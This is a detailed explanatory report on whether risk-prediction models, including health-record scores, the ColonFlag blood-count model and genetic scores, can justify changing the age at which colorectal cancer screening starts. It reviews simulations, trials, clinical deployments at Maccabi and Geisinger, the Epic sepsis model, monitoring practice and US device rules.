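Letting people with low scores wait would spare 29,500 people in their late forties from testing. Their yearly risk, about 18 per 100,000, is lower than the average at ages 40 to 44, so it is somewhat reasonable to treat them like the younger group. But about five cancers a year would occur among people no longer offered a test. A low score could also falsely reassure someone and lead them to ignore rectal bleeding.

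Inviting people by risk alone would reach 16% more cancers than the age rule with the same number of invitations. Screening would reach 12.7 more cancers in the younger group and 5.2 fewer in the older group. It would also cause both kinds of harm, each to different people.

The advantage depends heavily on the model. If the model had an AUC of 0.59, the best result in Raviez and colleagues' London study, 100,000 invitations chosen by risk would reach 49.2 cancers, compared with 48.0 under the age rule. An improvement that small could easily disappear if the model were slightly miscalibrated or if fewer people took part.

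### A model against the age-45 rule

Park and colleagues directly compared an XGBoost model with the age-45 rule, using records from All of Us, the US research programme. They gave the model only the diagnosis codes recorded at least 12 months before a person's first cancer diagnosis. They withheld age, sex, drugs and procedures to see how much diagnoses alone could predict. For people without cancer, the data ended two years before their last recorded condition. Everyone included had at least five recorded conditions.

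The researchers measured lift, which is how many times more common the disease is among the selected people than in the whole population. They first worked out what share of people each traditional rule selects. They then selected the same share using the model's highest scores and compared the two groups. The last two columns below follow from the published figures:

| Traditional rule | Share of people selected | Lift, rule | Lift, model | Highest possible lift | Share of cancers found, rule and model |
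|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45 or over | 64% | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 89% and 88% |
| Family history of any cancer | 20% | 0.98 | 3.09 | 5 | 20% and 62% |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | 5% | 2.70 | 7.72 | 20 | 14% and 39% |

The share of cancers a rule finds equals its lift multiplied by the share of people it selects. A rule that selects 64% of people can therefore have a lift of at most 1/0.64, or 1.56, which means it finds every cancer. Selecting people at random gives a lift of 1, so a useful rule's lift must be between 1 and 1.56 at this coverage. Because this range is narrow, the tie between the model and age is weak evidence of how they would compare if a health system could screen far fewer people.

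At 5% coverage, where the two methods can differ much more, the model found nearly three times as many cancers as family history did. Some of that advantage may come from errors in the family histories, which participants reported themselves. Park and colleagues acknowledge that under-reporting may have made the traditional factors look weaker than they are.

The larger problem for early screening is that the comparison covers adults of all ages. People under 45 made up 36% of the population but had 11% of the cancers, so a model can achieve a high lift by selecting older people, even if it has to infer age from diagnoses. In the United States, people aged 85 and over develop colorectal cancer at nearly four times the average rate for adults, so selecting by age alone can produce a lift of nearly 4.

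Park and colleagues argue that their model could find early-onset cancers because it has no age limit, but the main text of their paper has no separate analysis of people under 45. A lift of 7.72 across all ages does not show that the model can find these cancers. The nearest thing to evidence is a combined rule that selects everyone aged 45 or over plus some younger people with high scores. Its lift reached 1.41, compared with 1.39 for age alone, which would require the younger people it added to have a higher rate of cancer than the average participant. However, the difference was not statistically significant, and 1.41 was the highest value from a range of cutoffs.

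The model's score is also a different kind of information from family history, and less useful for setting a starting age. A person can know at 25 that a parent had colorectal cancer and plan decades of screening around it. The score came from records ending a year before diagnosis, when many of the cancers had probably already formed.

### The simulations behind the move to 45

When the USPSTF lowered the starting age in 2021, no trial had reported the effect of screening people aged 45 to 49 without symptoms. The panel relied partly on simulations in *Modeling Study* (Knudsen, Rutter and colleagues, 2021), which used three models from separate teams to follow hypothetical 40-year-olds at average risk until death. In each model, people are born without adenomas and may develop them as they age, and some adenomas grow into cancer.

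The researchers fitted the models to US data from before screening became common. They then raised the risk by 19% to reflect the increase in cancer among people aged 20 to 44 since the late 1970s, and also tested increases of zero and 52%. Knudsen and colleagues assumed that colonoscopy detects 95% of the cancers and large adenomas within its reach, and that FIT detects 74% of cancers but only 22% of advanced adenomas. Everyone in the simulations had every test on time, including any follow-up colonoscopy.

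Without screening, 77 to 85 of every 1,000 people developed colorectal cancer and 32 to 34 died of it. Two of the strategies starting at 45 had these results, with ranges across the three models:

| Screening from 45 to 75 | Lifetime colonoscopies per 1,000 people | Life-years gained per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy every 10 years | 4,212–4,300 | 301–369 |
| FIT every year | 1,602–1,824 | 291–348 |

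For every 1,000 people, starting screening at 45 instead of 50 added 22 to 27 life-years, depending on the test. That averages 8 to 10 days per person, though most people gained nothing and a few gained years. The earlier start prevented two or three cancers and about one death, and required 161 to 784 more colonoscopies.

Knudsen and colleagues called a strategy efficient if no other strategy of the same type, or mix of strategies, gave more life-years with fewer colonoscopies. They also counted strategies that came very close as efficient. Of the 49 strategies that were efficient in all three models, 41 started screening at 45. But 45 was the youngest starting age they tested, so this result can't show that 45 is better than 40.

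*Association of Reducing the Recommended Colorectal Cancer Screening Age With Cancer Incidence* simulates different starting ages for Canadians born from 1973 to 1992. Compared with starting at 50, starting at 45 prevented 12,188 cancers and 5,261 deaths over 40 years, and starting at 40 prevented 18,135 cancers and 7,988 deaths. Lowering the age from 45 to 40 therefore prevented about half as many additional cancers and deaths as lowering it from 50 to 45.

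The best age to start screening also depends on the goal. *Optimal timing of a colonoscopy screening schedule depends on adenoma detection* simulated people who have four screening colonoscopies in their lives. The best age for the first colonoscopy was 45 to prevent cancers, 47 to prevent deaths and 40 to gain life-years.

Such estimates are less certain for younger people because nobody knows how many of their adenomas would become cancer. Two of Knudsen and colleagues' models assume that any adenoma could. The third, MISCAN, assumes that some never will and that adenomas formed at a young age are especially likely to be harmless, so it predicts less benefit from removing them at 45. None of the three simulates family history or a score from health records, so they estimate what an average person gains from starting earlier, but not how much more a high-scoring person would gain.

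### Complications and capacity

The simulations include both serious complications of colonoscopy and lesser ones, such as vomiting and dehydration. Starting colonoscopy every ten years at age 45 rather than 50 required 784 more colonoscopies per 1,000 people. Across the main screening strategies, the earlier start caused at most two more complications per 1,000 people. If the increase of two was for colonoscopy screening, as seems likely, there were about 2.6 complications per 1,000 extra colonoscopies.

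This rate is probably too high for people in their early forties. A person who starts at 45 has colonoscopies at 45, 55, 65 and 75, while one who starts at 50 has them at 50, 60 and 70. The extra colonoscopy therefore comes at 75, when heart problems in particular are more likely. Knudsen and colleagues give only lifetime totals, so we can't calculate a separate rate for younger adults from their results.

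At 2.6 complications per 1,000 colonoscopies, giving one to each of the 29,500 high-scoring people in the first example would cause about 75 complications. Some people would also have polyps removed needlessly. Knudsen and colleagues assumed that doctors find and remove other polyps in 14% of people without adenomas, which would mean up to 4,100 of the 29,500. The benefits would be finding the 12.7 cancers expected in the first year and preventing some later cancers by removing adenomas.

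Offering FIT first would avoid most of the harm. At a specificity of 95%, about 1,500 of the 29,500 people would need a colonoscopy, and about four would have a complication. However, FIT misses most advanced adenomas, so it prevents fewer cancers than colonoscopy.

Even if each procedure is safe, capacity is a problem. Roughly 22 million Americans are aged 40 to 44, so inviting the same proportion of them would add about 6.5 million people. In his presentation to ACS NCCRT, Robert Smith warned of a growing shortage of gastroenterologists relative to the size and distribution of the population. If appointments are scarce, a colonoscopy for a 41-year-old with a high score may delay one for a 60-year-old with a positive FIT, who is much more likely to have cancer.

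### How to calculate a personal starting age

Screening can start at the age when a person's risk reaches that of an average person at the standard starting age. Jeon, Du and colleagues used this approach in *Determining Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Starting Age of Screening* (2018), with data from 9,748 people with colorectal cancer and 10,590 without. They combined family history with a score for 19 lifestyle and environmental factors and another for 63 genetic variants. They used national cancer rates to convert each person's relative risk into a 10-year risk, and compared it with that of an average person aged 50, the usual starting age at the time.

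A simplified version with yearly rates shows how the calculation works. The US rates for 2022 imply about 33 cancers per 100,000 people a year at exactly 45. A woman with twice the average risk for her age reaches that level when the average is 16.5 per 100,000, which is at about 40. The same method gives these starting ages:

| Risk compared with others of the same age | Starting age |
|---|---|
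| Average | 45 |
| 1.5 times | 42 |
| 2 times | 40 |
| 3 times | 36 |

The rate of colorectal cancer roughly doubles every five years before age 50, so someone with twice the average risk would start screening about five years earlier. Someone with half the average risk would wait until about 50 or later.

In Jeon and colleagues' study, screening would start 12 years earlier for men in the highest-risk tenth than for men in the lowest-risk tenth, and 14 years earlier for women. However, the model's AUC after adjustment for age was only 0.63 for men and 0.62 for women, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for family history alone.

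A model can have a modest AUC even when the people at highest and lowest risk differ greatly, because most people are near the middle. If the logarithm of risk follows a bell curve, an AUC of 0.62 or 0.63 means that only 3% to 4% of people have at least twice the average risk for their age, and they would have 8% to 11% of the cancers. If only these people were screened from 40, about nine in ten cancers at ages 40 to 44 would occur in people who weren't being screened.

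Jeon and colleagues used data from people of European descent because too few samples were available from other groups, according to Medical Xpress' *Colorectal cancer* (2018). The national rates they used were also for non-Hispanic White Americans. Genetic scores may work less well in other populations. *Implications of Lifestyle Factors and Polygenic Risk Score for Absolute Risk Prediction*, a later study that also combines lifestyle and genes, reports that researchers had linked more than 100 common variants to colorectal cancer but had validated only 24 in East Asian populations.

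Health-record scores are harder to turn into a starting age because they change. Inherited variants stay the same for life, so a genetic score calculated at 25 can still be used at 40. A health-record score may rise after a visit for tiredness and fall as unrelated entries are added. By the calculation above, a flag that multiplies risk by 2.9, as in the three-year example from Sun and colleagues' study, would move the starting age to about 37. But that study measured whether the model could predict a diagnosis about three years later, not whether the person would remain at higher risk for decades.

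### What trials of risk-based screening found

The largest colorectal trial to use a risk score is TARGET-C, at six centres in China. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of risk-adapted colorectal cancer screening* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,373 people aged 50 to 74. The researchers randomly assigned them to one colonoscopy, yearly FIT or risk-adapted screening, and followed them through four yearly rounds. In the risk-adapted group, people with high scores were due a colonoscopy and everyone else was due FIT.

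| | One colonoscopy | Yearly FIT | Risk-adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part at least once | 42.3% | 99.8% | 92.5% |
| Had advanced neoplasia detected | 2.8% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Colonoscopies per advanced neoplasm found | 15.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Cost to society per advanced neoplasm found, in yuan | 15,341 | 21,754 | 24,300 |

The differences in detection were not statistically significant. Risk-adapted screening needed fewer colonoscopies per finding than colonoscopy for everyone, but more than FIT, and it cost the most. Only 49% of high-risk people had their colonoscopy in the first round, which was a major weakness. The trial did not offer FIT to those who refused, so a high score could leave someone with no test.

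Chen and colleagues also simulated the next 15 years at the participation rates seen in the trial. Compared with no screening, colonoscopy reduced deaths by 24.8%, FIT by 29.5% and risk-adapted screening by 21.5%. Colonoscopy prevented the most cancers but not the most deaths, so the paper's claim that it outperformed the other two is true only for cancers. Oddly, FIT prevented a smaller share of deaths when everyone took part (25.5%) than at the lower participation rates, so small differences in these results are not reliable.

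The trial also shows how a simple score can disadvantage a whole group. The score gave up to two points for age and one each for male sex, family history, smoking and a body mass index of at least 23, with four points counting as high risk. A woman aged 50 to 54 could score at most three, so she could not count as high risk even if she smoked, was overweight and had an affected parent. Significantly more women had advanced neoplasia detected in the colonoscopy group (1.8%) than in the risk-adapted group (1.2%).

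TARGET-C used risk to choose a test for people who were all old enough for screening, so it did not test different starting ages. The best trial of risk-based starting ages is in breast cancer. *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues) reports on WISDOM, a US trial that randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 to yearly mammograms or a schedule based on risk. The trial assessed risk using a questionnaire-based model, sequencing of nine genes and a score based on many common genetic variants.

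The schedule ranged from a scan every six months, alternating mammography and MRI, to no screening for the time being. Women in their forties with a five-year risk below 1.3% could wait until their risk reached that level or they turned 50. Of the risk-based group, 27% were in this lowest-risk category, 63% were at average risk, 8% had elevated risk and 2% were in the highest category.

After a median of 5.1 years, 21 women in the risk-based group and 31 in the yearly group had a cancer of stage IIB or higher, meaning a large tumour or one that has spread. The rates were 30 and 48 per 100,000 women a year. The trial tested whether risk-based screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a chosen margin. That margin was 50 extra cancers per 100,000 women a year, more than the whole rate in the yearly group, so risk-based screening could have passed with nearly twice as many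 advanced cancers. The actual result was much more reassuring, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference running from 40.2 fewer cancers to 4.1 more per 100,000 women a year.

The trial of risk-based breast cancer screening did not establish that this approach lowers the chance of more advanced cancers, because the confidence interval includes no difference. *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer* (Fernandez, 2025) nevertheless reported that it can. Risk-based screening also did not reduce biopsies, its other main aim, although women screened this way had fewer mammograms.

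WISDOM supports the general idea that a screening schedule can vary with risk without an obvious increase in advanced cancers. But its main result combines women who had more screening with women who had less, so it can't show that waiting was safe for those at low risk. Extra scans for high-risk women could have offset cancers missed in low-risk women. Five years would also be too short for a similar colorectal trial, because polyps take so long to become cancer. And WISDOM assessed risk using genes and questionnaires, so its result does not apply to models trained on health records.

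### One age or many?

A single age is easy to remember, and a doctor or reminder system needs only a date of birth to apply it. Simplicity matters because people lose more benefit by missing tests than they gain by starting earlier. In Knudsen and colleagues' simulations, starting at 45 instead of 50 added 8% to 9% to the life-years gained from screening. Having FIT every three years instead of every year reduced that gain by 18% to 23%, and having only the first colonoscopy reduced it by 25% to 44%.

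In 2023, 35% of Americans aged 45 to 75 were not up to date with screening. *Canadian Colorectal Cancer Screening Guidelines* describes a 2019 simulation in which starting screening at 45 was cost-effective, but less so than increasing uptake among people over 50 or at above-average risk. A health system with limited money might therefore do more good by reminding 55-year-olds to get screened than by using a model to estimate the risk of 40-year-olds.

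Two randomised trials found that telling people their own risk had no overall effect on whether they got tested, although supporters of personal screening ages could argue that it would encourage testing. *Colorectal cancer screening based on predicted risk* (Plys, Bulliard and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 515 Swiss people aged 50 to 69 received either a brochure with their personal risk and a recommended test or the usual brochure. Six months later, 50% of the first group and 49% of the second had been screened.

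The personal brochure increased the share of people who had a test that suited their risk from 23% to 37%. The average 15-year risk was 1.4%, and FIT was recommended for people with a risk below 3%, so the brochure probably worked mainly by steering people away from colonoscopy. That could free colonoscopy appointments for people who need them more.

The other trial included 1,084 patients at 41 US clinics. According to ACP's *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025), 36.8% of patients completed screening after a personalised decision aid and 41.0% after a generic one, a difference that could be due to chance. Personalised notices to doctors made no significant difference either. Both trials involved people already old enough for screening, so a 40-year-old invited unexpectedly might respond differently.

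People on both sides can argue from equal treatment. Under a single age, nobody loses a test because they are a woman, live in a particular area or rarely see a doctor. But a single age denies screening to a 43-year-old at high risk while offering it to a 46-year-old at low risk. Guidelines already make exceptions for known risk factors, and a reliable score would extend them. Many people seem comfortable with varying the schedule by risk. Among the 18,031 women who joined WISDOM but chose their own schedule, 89% picked the risk-based one, though women who volunteer for such a study may be more likely than others to favour it.

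The strength of these arguments depends on which of the three policies a health system adopts. If it only adds earlier screening for people with high scores, everyone else is still offered screening at 45, so a 41-year-old whom the model misses is no worse off than today. If it also lets people with low scores wait, the same error could leave a 46-year-old without a test that would have found a cancer. Letting people wait, or replacing the age rule, therefore requires stronger evidence than inviting some people early.

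## What has happened when colorectal cancer models were used in clinics?

As of early December 2026, no health system appears to have used a model built for early-onset colorectal cancer to guide patients' care. No one appears to have published a prospective test of such a model either, in which researchers score patients first and then wait to see who develops the disease. Fan and colleagues and Lau and colleagues worked from stored records, and Imperiale and colleagues conducted interviews about Colon Age but did not follow anyone's health.

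Broderick (2026) reported in September, in *Blood work may tell us a person's likelihood of developing colorectal cancer*, that routine blood tests may help predict who will develop the disease before 45. The closest practical experience is with a blood-count model for older adults. Medial EarlySign, an Israeli company, developed the model, which has been called MeScore, ColonFlag and LGI Flag.

### How ColonFlag uses a blood count

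A complete blood count is a routine test with about 20 measurements, including haemoglobin, red cell size, and the numbers of platelets and white cells. Many colorectal tumours bleed slowly, which depletes the body's iron. The body then makes smaller red cells of more uneven size, and haemoglobin eventually falls. ColonFlag uses decision trees to combine these measurements with age, sex and any earlier blood counts.

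Earlier counts matter because a decline can be a warning sign even when each result is normal. Suppose a man's haemoglobin was 15.2 grams per decilitre two years ago, 14.6 last year and 13.9 now. Maccabi Healthcare Services, the Israeli health organisation whose records the company used, counts a man as anaemic below 13.5, so all three results are normal. The downward trend can still raise his score, even though a doctor who saw only the latest result might not act on it.

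The score runs from 0 to 100 and is not a probability, so nobody can check its calibration directly. It also requires a blood count, which many healthy 35-year-olds don't have on file. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence*, a briefing from England's advisory body on treatments and medical technology, describes the score as intended for people over 40.

### Tests on old records

In *Development and validation of a predictive model for detection of colorectal cancer* (2016), Kinar, Kalkstein and colleagues used the records of 779,654 Maccabi members aged 40 or over. They built their model on 80% of the members and reported an AUC of 0.82 in the other 20%. The AUC was 0.81 on British records.

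*Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer* (Birks, Bankhead and colleagues, 2017) then tested it on 2.5 million British patients over 40. The Oxford team sent the company blood counts without the outcomes, and a company representative ran the algorithm and returned the scores. This kept the software secret and prevented the company from knowing who had cancer.

| Time from blood count to diagnosis | AUC |
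|---|---|
| 3–6 months | 0.844 |
| 6–12 months | 0.813 |
| 18–24 months | 0.776 |
| 24–36 months | 0.751 |
| 18–24 months, compared with people of the same age and sex | 0.583 |

The last row is the most relevant to setting a screening age. Birks and colleagues acknowledge that most of ColonFlag's predictive power comes from age. Among people of the same age, ColonFlag did about as well as BLOODTRACC, the other blood-count model tested in England.

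In a US test on 900 people with colorectal cancer and 16,195 without, aged 40 to 89, the model had an AUC of 0.80. According to NICE, it was better at finding cancers on the right side of the colon than on the left. This makes it less suited to early-onset disease, which is concentrated in the rectum and the section of colon just above it. Accuracy for people in their forties does not appear to have been reported separately for any of these tests.

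Kinar, Akiva and colleagues (2017), in *Performance analysis of a machine learning flagging system*, scored 112,584 Maccabi members aged 50 to 75 using blood counts from late 2007. In 2008, 133 of them were diagnosed with colorectal cancer. Flagging the top 1% of scores identified 23 of these patients and missed 110. Doctors were already investigating about a third of the cancer patients at the time of the blood test, so some of the 23 may already have been under investigation.

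The link between high scores and cancer also weakened quickly. Among the 1,094 people with the highest scores, there were 23 colorectal cancers in the first year, six in the second and two in the fifth, by which time their rate was not clearly above average. A high score therefore seems to indicate a cancer that is already present. It may be a good reason to test someone soon, but it is a weak basis for deciding when they should start regular screening.

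Medial EarlySign staff were among the researchers in both Kinar studies. The company's page for potential users, *LGI/Colon-Flag*, generously labels the 2017 study "prospective". NICE classes it as retrospective, which seems right because the study used blood tests that were nine years old.

### Maccabi and Geisinger

Two health systems have published results from using the model on patients who were overdue for screening. *Computer-assisted flagging of individuals at high risk of colorectal cancer* (Goshen, Choman and colleagues, 2018) describes the programme at Maccabi, which notified flagged patients' doctors and asked them to follow up. The company's page credits this study to Maccabi, but the study's first author, Ran Goshen, worked for the company.

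Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, began its programme in 2019. Each week, the software scored about 450 patients aged 50 to 75 who were overdue for screening and had just had a blood count, and it flagged about 11. A nurse checked the flagged patients' charts, called them to say that an "additional analysis" had identified them as being at higher risk, and offered to book a colonoscopy. After three failed calls, the nurse sent a certified letter.

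Park, Chan and colleagues, in *Cancer Screening Outreach Guided by Machine Learning* (2026), analysed the results. Two of the figures in the Geisinger column, the number of colonoscopies and the share of flags they represent, are estimates from the published averages:

| | Maccabi | Geisinger |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 79,671 people | 62,485 scores from 32,782 people |
| Flagged | 688 people | 1,521 scores |
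| Followed by a colonoscopy | 254 (37%) | About 360 (24%); 16% within six months |
| Cancers found | 19 | 23 |
| Cancers per 100 colonoscopies | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Results under 50 | None reported | None; analysis covers ages 51–75 |

At Maccabi, researchers matched records and found another 15 cancers, most of them diagnosed elsewhere. A promotional account in Clinical Leader, *Pioneering Medial AI-based tool identify patients at high risk*, adds that the colonoscopies found 22 advanced adenomas.

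These yields are high. At Geisinger, colonoscopies in overdue patients whom the model had not flagged found cancer in only 0.84% of cases. The model found people worth testing, but their average age was in the late sixties. At an incidence of 20 cancers per 100,000 people a year, and with the sensitivity and specificity reported for Geisinger's cutoff (27.7% and 97.5%), about one flagged person in 450 would have cancer. Even that estimate is optimistic for people aged 40 to 44, because much of the model's accuracy comes from comparing older people with younger ones.

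### Did the Geisinger programme save lives?

Flagged patients were older and sicker than the others, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Park, Chan and colleagues instead used regression discontinuity, comparing patients just above the cutoff, who got a call, with patients just below it, who did not. The two groups should otherwise have been nearly identical. Within six months, about 5.9% of those just below the cutoff had a colonoscopy, and the programme raised this by 6.9 percentage points. This is believable evidence that the calls roughly doubled the rate.

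The paper's other main result is much harder to believe. The rate of death from any cause within two years was 6.2 percentage points lower just above the cutoff than just below it, where it was about 14.3%. INFORMS, the publisher, put this result in the headline of its press release, *AI-Guided Outreach Increased Cancer Screenings and Reduced Mortality, New Study Finds*.

For every 100 flagged patients, the programme led to about seven additional colonoscopies within six months. If 6.4% of those found cancer, that is less than half a cancer, which can't explain six fewer deaths. Park, Chan and colleagues suggest that the programme may also have led to earlier diagnosis of other cancers, but they had no data on causes of death. In their appendix, they found no strong evidence that flagged patients had colorectal cancer diagnosed earlier, though this analysis included only 82 cancers. The cancers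 in flagged patients were, if anything, more advanced.

The way the researchers selected patients could explain the difference in mortality more simply. They excluded about 270 flagged cases, roughly one in seven of all flags, because the nurse checked the chart and did not pursue them for reasons such as chemotherapy, a hospital stay or death. Nobody checked the charts of unflagged patients, so equally ill people stayed in the comparison group. If the same share of flagged cases was excluded near the cutoff, and about half of those patients died within two years, including them would erase the difference. The paper's balance checks compare age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance, none of which would reveal this problem.

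The claim of fewer deaths therefore deserves very little confidence until someone repeats the analysis with those patients included or, better still, runs a randomised trial.

### Between a correct score and a benefit

Suppose a model correctly flags a patient who has cancer. Several things can still go wrong.

**Alerts may not lead to a colonoscopy.** At Maccabi, 63% of flagged patients had no colonoscopy performed by the organisation's doctors. The published summary does not separate cases where doctors ignored the alert from those where patients refused or went elsewhere. Geisinger gave a nurse 16 hours a week to call flagged patients so that it did not have to rely on busy doctors, and only about 12% of these patients had to be sent a letter instead.

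The bigger problem at Geisinger was that flagged patients often didn't have the colonoscopy. *Collaboration to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening Using Machine Learning* (Underberger, Boell and colleagues, 2022) reported that the programme scheduled colonoscopies for 68.1% of flagged patients. In the later analysis, only 16% of flags led to a completed colonoscopy within six months. The two figures cover different periods, and some patients may have gone to other hospitals, but many of the scheduled colonoscopies probably didn't take place. Reporting bookings instead of completed tests can make a programme look four times as successful. However, these patients had already put off screening, so younger people who had never been invited might respond better.

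**A low score could reassure someone with symptoms, who might then delay care.** At Geisinger's cutoff, the model misses about 72% of cancers, and it is worst at detecting those on the left side of the bowel, where tumours tend to bleed visibly. Medial EarlySign warns that the model is not for ruling people out of screening. There seems to be no study of how often low scores delay care. Geisinger's nurses called only flagged patients, which limits this danger, but displaying a score in every patient's record would remove that protection.

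**Flagged patients delay colonoscopies for sicker ones.** Suppose a unit receives 50 referrals a week and performs 50 colonoscopies. If a model adds five referrals a week and the unit adds no staff, the backlog reaches 100 after 20 weeks, and everyone waits two weeks longer, including people with bleeding or a positive FIT.

Geisinger set its cutoff partly by capacity and reserved three to five appointments a week for flagged patients. This was more than enough, since the programme generated less than one additional colonoscopy a week. The paper's figure of 1.3 matches all colonoscopies in flagged patients within three months, including those that would have happened anyway. Nobody has reported whether other patients waited longer. A model for people under 45 could flag far more people, with far fewer cancers among them, so it would increase demand for colonoscopies much more.

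### How retraining can reinforce a mistake

Using a model changes the records from which its developers may later retrain it. Suppose a model flags 2,000 people and leaves another 2,000 unflagged, but is completely wrong about who is at risk. Each group has 100 people with a high-risk polyp. Because of the flags, doctors perform colonoscopies on 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, and they find every polyp in the people they examine:

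| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high-risk polyp | 100 | 100 |
| Found in the first round | 40 | 10 |
| Found after retraining | 60 | 5 |

After the first round, high-risk polyps appear four times as common in the flagged group. Developers retrain the model on these records, and it gives the same people higher scores. Doctors now examine 60% of the flagged group and 5% of the other group. In a new set of 4,000 people with the same characteristics, high-risk polyps appear 12 times as common in the flagged group, although the true rates in the two groups are still equal.

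This feedback loop especially affects polyps, because few are found without a colonoscopy. Cancers are usually diagnosed eventually, but the effect can still distort a comparison over a year or two. Park, Chan and colleagues note that unflagged patients at Geisinger were more likely to have undiagnosed cancers, because the programme did not invite them for colonoscopy. Geisinger did not update the model during the study, so these missed diagnoses could not affect its predictions.

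Counting findings per colonoscopy instead of per person removes much of the distortion. In the example, 5% of colonoscopies in each group find a high-risk polyp, which shows that the model is useless. This comparison works only if the people examined are typical of their group. Offering the same test to a random sample of unflagged people is a more reliable check. Keeping a record of who was flagged also lets developers account for the flags when they retrain the model.

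### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a widely used model performing poorly is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model, which was developed by Epic, a large supplier of health-record software. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

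Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.63. At the cutoff they studied, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

Part of the problem was label leakage. The original model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. A colorectal cancer model would have the same fault if its inputs included laxatives prescribed before a colonoscopy. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model to depend less on antibiotic orders, had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before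 use. The 2021 figures therefore apply to the original version and are weak evidence of the revised version's accuracy. Hospitals had been using the original version for years before an independent team published a large test of it.

### Silent running, staged release and monitoring

A hospital can find many such faults before a model affects anyone by running it silently, which means the software scores current patients but doctors and patients don't see the results. The team can check whether laboratory results arrive in the right units, how many people the model would flag each week, and how many of those are already under investigation. A silent run uses only the data available on the day, unlike a test on old records. The team should decide in advance what to do if it finds a dangerous result that everyone has missed, such as very severe anaemia.

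Silent running reveals technical faults quickly, but measuring accuracy for a rare disease this way takes a long time. A health system with 200,000 patients aged 20 to 44 would expect about 22 colorectal cancers a year in that group. If the model flagged 11 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 31% to 69%. To get a more precise estimate, several health systems would have to pool their results, or one would have to wait for years.

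If the silent results are good, the hospital can release the model in stages. For example, it could start alerts in three of its 12 clinics and add three more every few months, in random order. The clinics still waiting would serve as a fair comparison. A nurse or doctor could review each flag before anyone contacts the patient, as at Geisinger. Researchers should count every flagged patient in the results, including those the reviewer decides not to call.

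Monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use, because laboratories, coding habits and patients change. Deaths and advanced cancers take years to count, so a hospital also needs measures that move sooner:

| What to track | What a sudden change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | A laboratory has changed its equipment or units |
| Scores with missing inputs | Part of the data feed has failed |
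| Flagged patients who complete a test | Staff are ignoring alerts, or appointments are scarce |
| Cancers and high-risk polyps per 100 colonoscopies | The model has become less accurate, or different people are accepting the offer |
| Waits for patients with symptoms or a positive FIT | Flagged patients are displacing sicker ones |

The hospital should track these figures separately by age, sex and ethnic group. It also needs to agree beforehand on which results would require switching the alerts off, and to name someone with the authority to do so.

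## What must be shown before a model may change when a person is screened?

A hospital can switch a model on, but it can't make a guideline panel endorse earlier screening or make an insurer pay for it. In the United States, four kinds of organisation each control part of the decision:

| Who | What they decide | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline panels, such as the USPSTF | Who should be offered screening | Benefits that outweigh the harms in people without symptoms |
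| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether a company may sell software that counts as a medical device | Evidence that the software is safe and effective for its stated use |
| Insurers | Whether to pay for a test, and how much the patient owes | A guideline recommendation, or a doctor's case that the test is necessary |
| Hospitals | Whether to use the model on their own patients | Accuracy in those patients, and enough staff and colonoscopy appointments |

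Approval from one of them does not mean the others will approve. The FDA could authorise a model because it estimates risk accurately, even if nobody had shown that screening 38-year-olds with high scores benefits them.

### Three checklists for judging a study

Researchers have agreed on several tools for reporting and judging studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists 27 items that a paper should report. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a set of questions for judging whether a study's methods are likely to have biased its results, and whether its patients resemble those the reader is interested in. Readers need both because a paper can report every TRIPOD+AI item and still describe a bad model.

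The table applies some of the main items to three of the early-onset models:

| Question | Model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the participants resemble the people a clinic would score? | Ohio State | No. Doctors had already sent all of them for a colonoscopy. |
| Would every predictor exist when the clinic runs the model? | Ohio State | No. Healthy people have no "reason for colonoscopy". |
| Were there enough cases? | Ohio State | Not for cancer. About four were in the test set, and a common rule of thumb is at least 100. |
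| Are the predictors free of information about the outcome? | OneFlorida+ | Probably not in the standard version, which included codes for metastases. |
| Did the researchers handle missing data well? | OneFlorida+ | No. They filled gaps with averages, although cases had fewer gaps than controls. |
| Does the paper report calibration and results by ethnic group? | OneFlorida+ | Neither. |
| Does the gap between predictors and diagnosis suit the purpose? | Truveta's GPT-4o | Not for screening. The data ran up to the diagnosis. |

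The most common failing is a lack of external validation, which applies to these three models, Colon Age and Cleveland Clinic's score. The next most common is calibration in ordinary young adults, since all five models were built on case-control samples or colonoscopy patients.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting checklist for small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. It covers how often they followed the system's advice, what errors occurred and how the system fitted into their work. No model for early-onset colorectal cancer appears to have been tested in such a study.

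### When US law treats the model as a medical device

Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a device in 2016. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of the full text. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
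2. It works with medical information about the patient, or with other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations, but does not direct or replace the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

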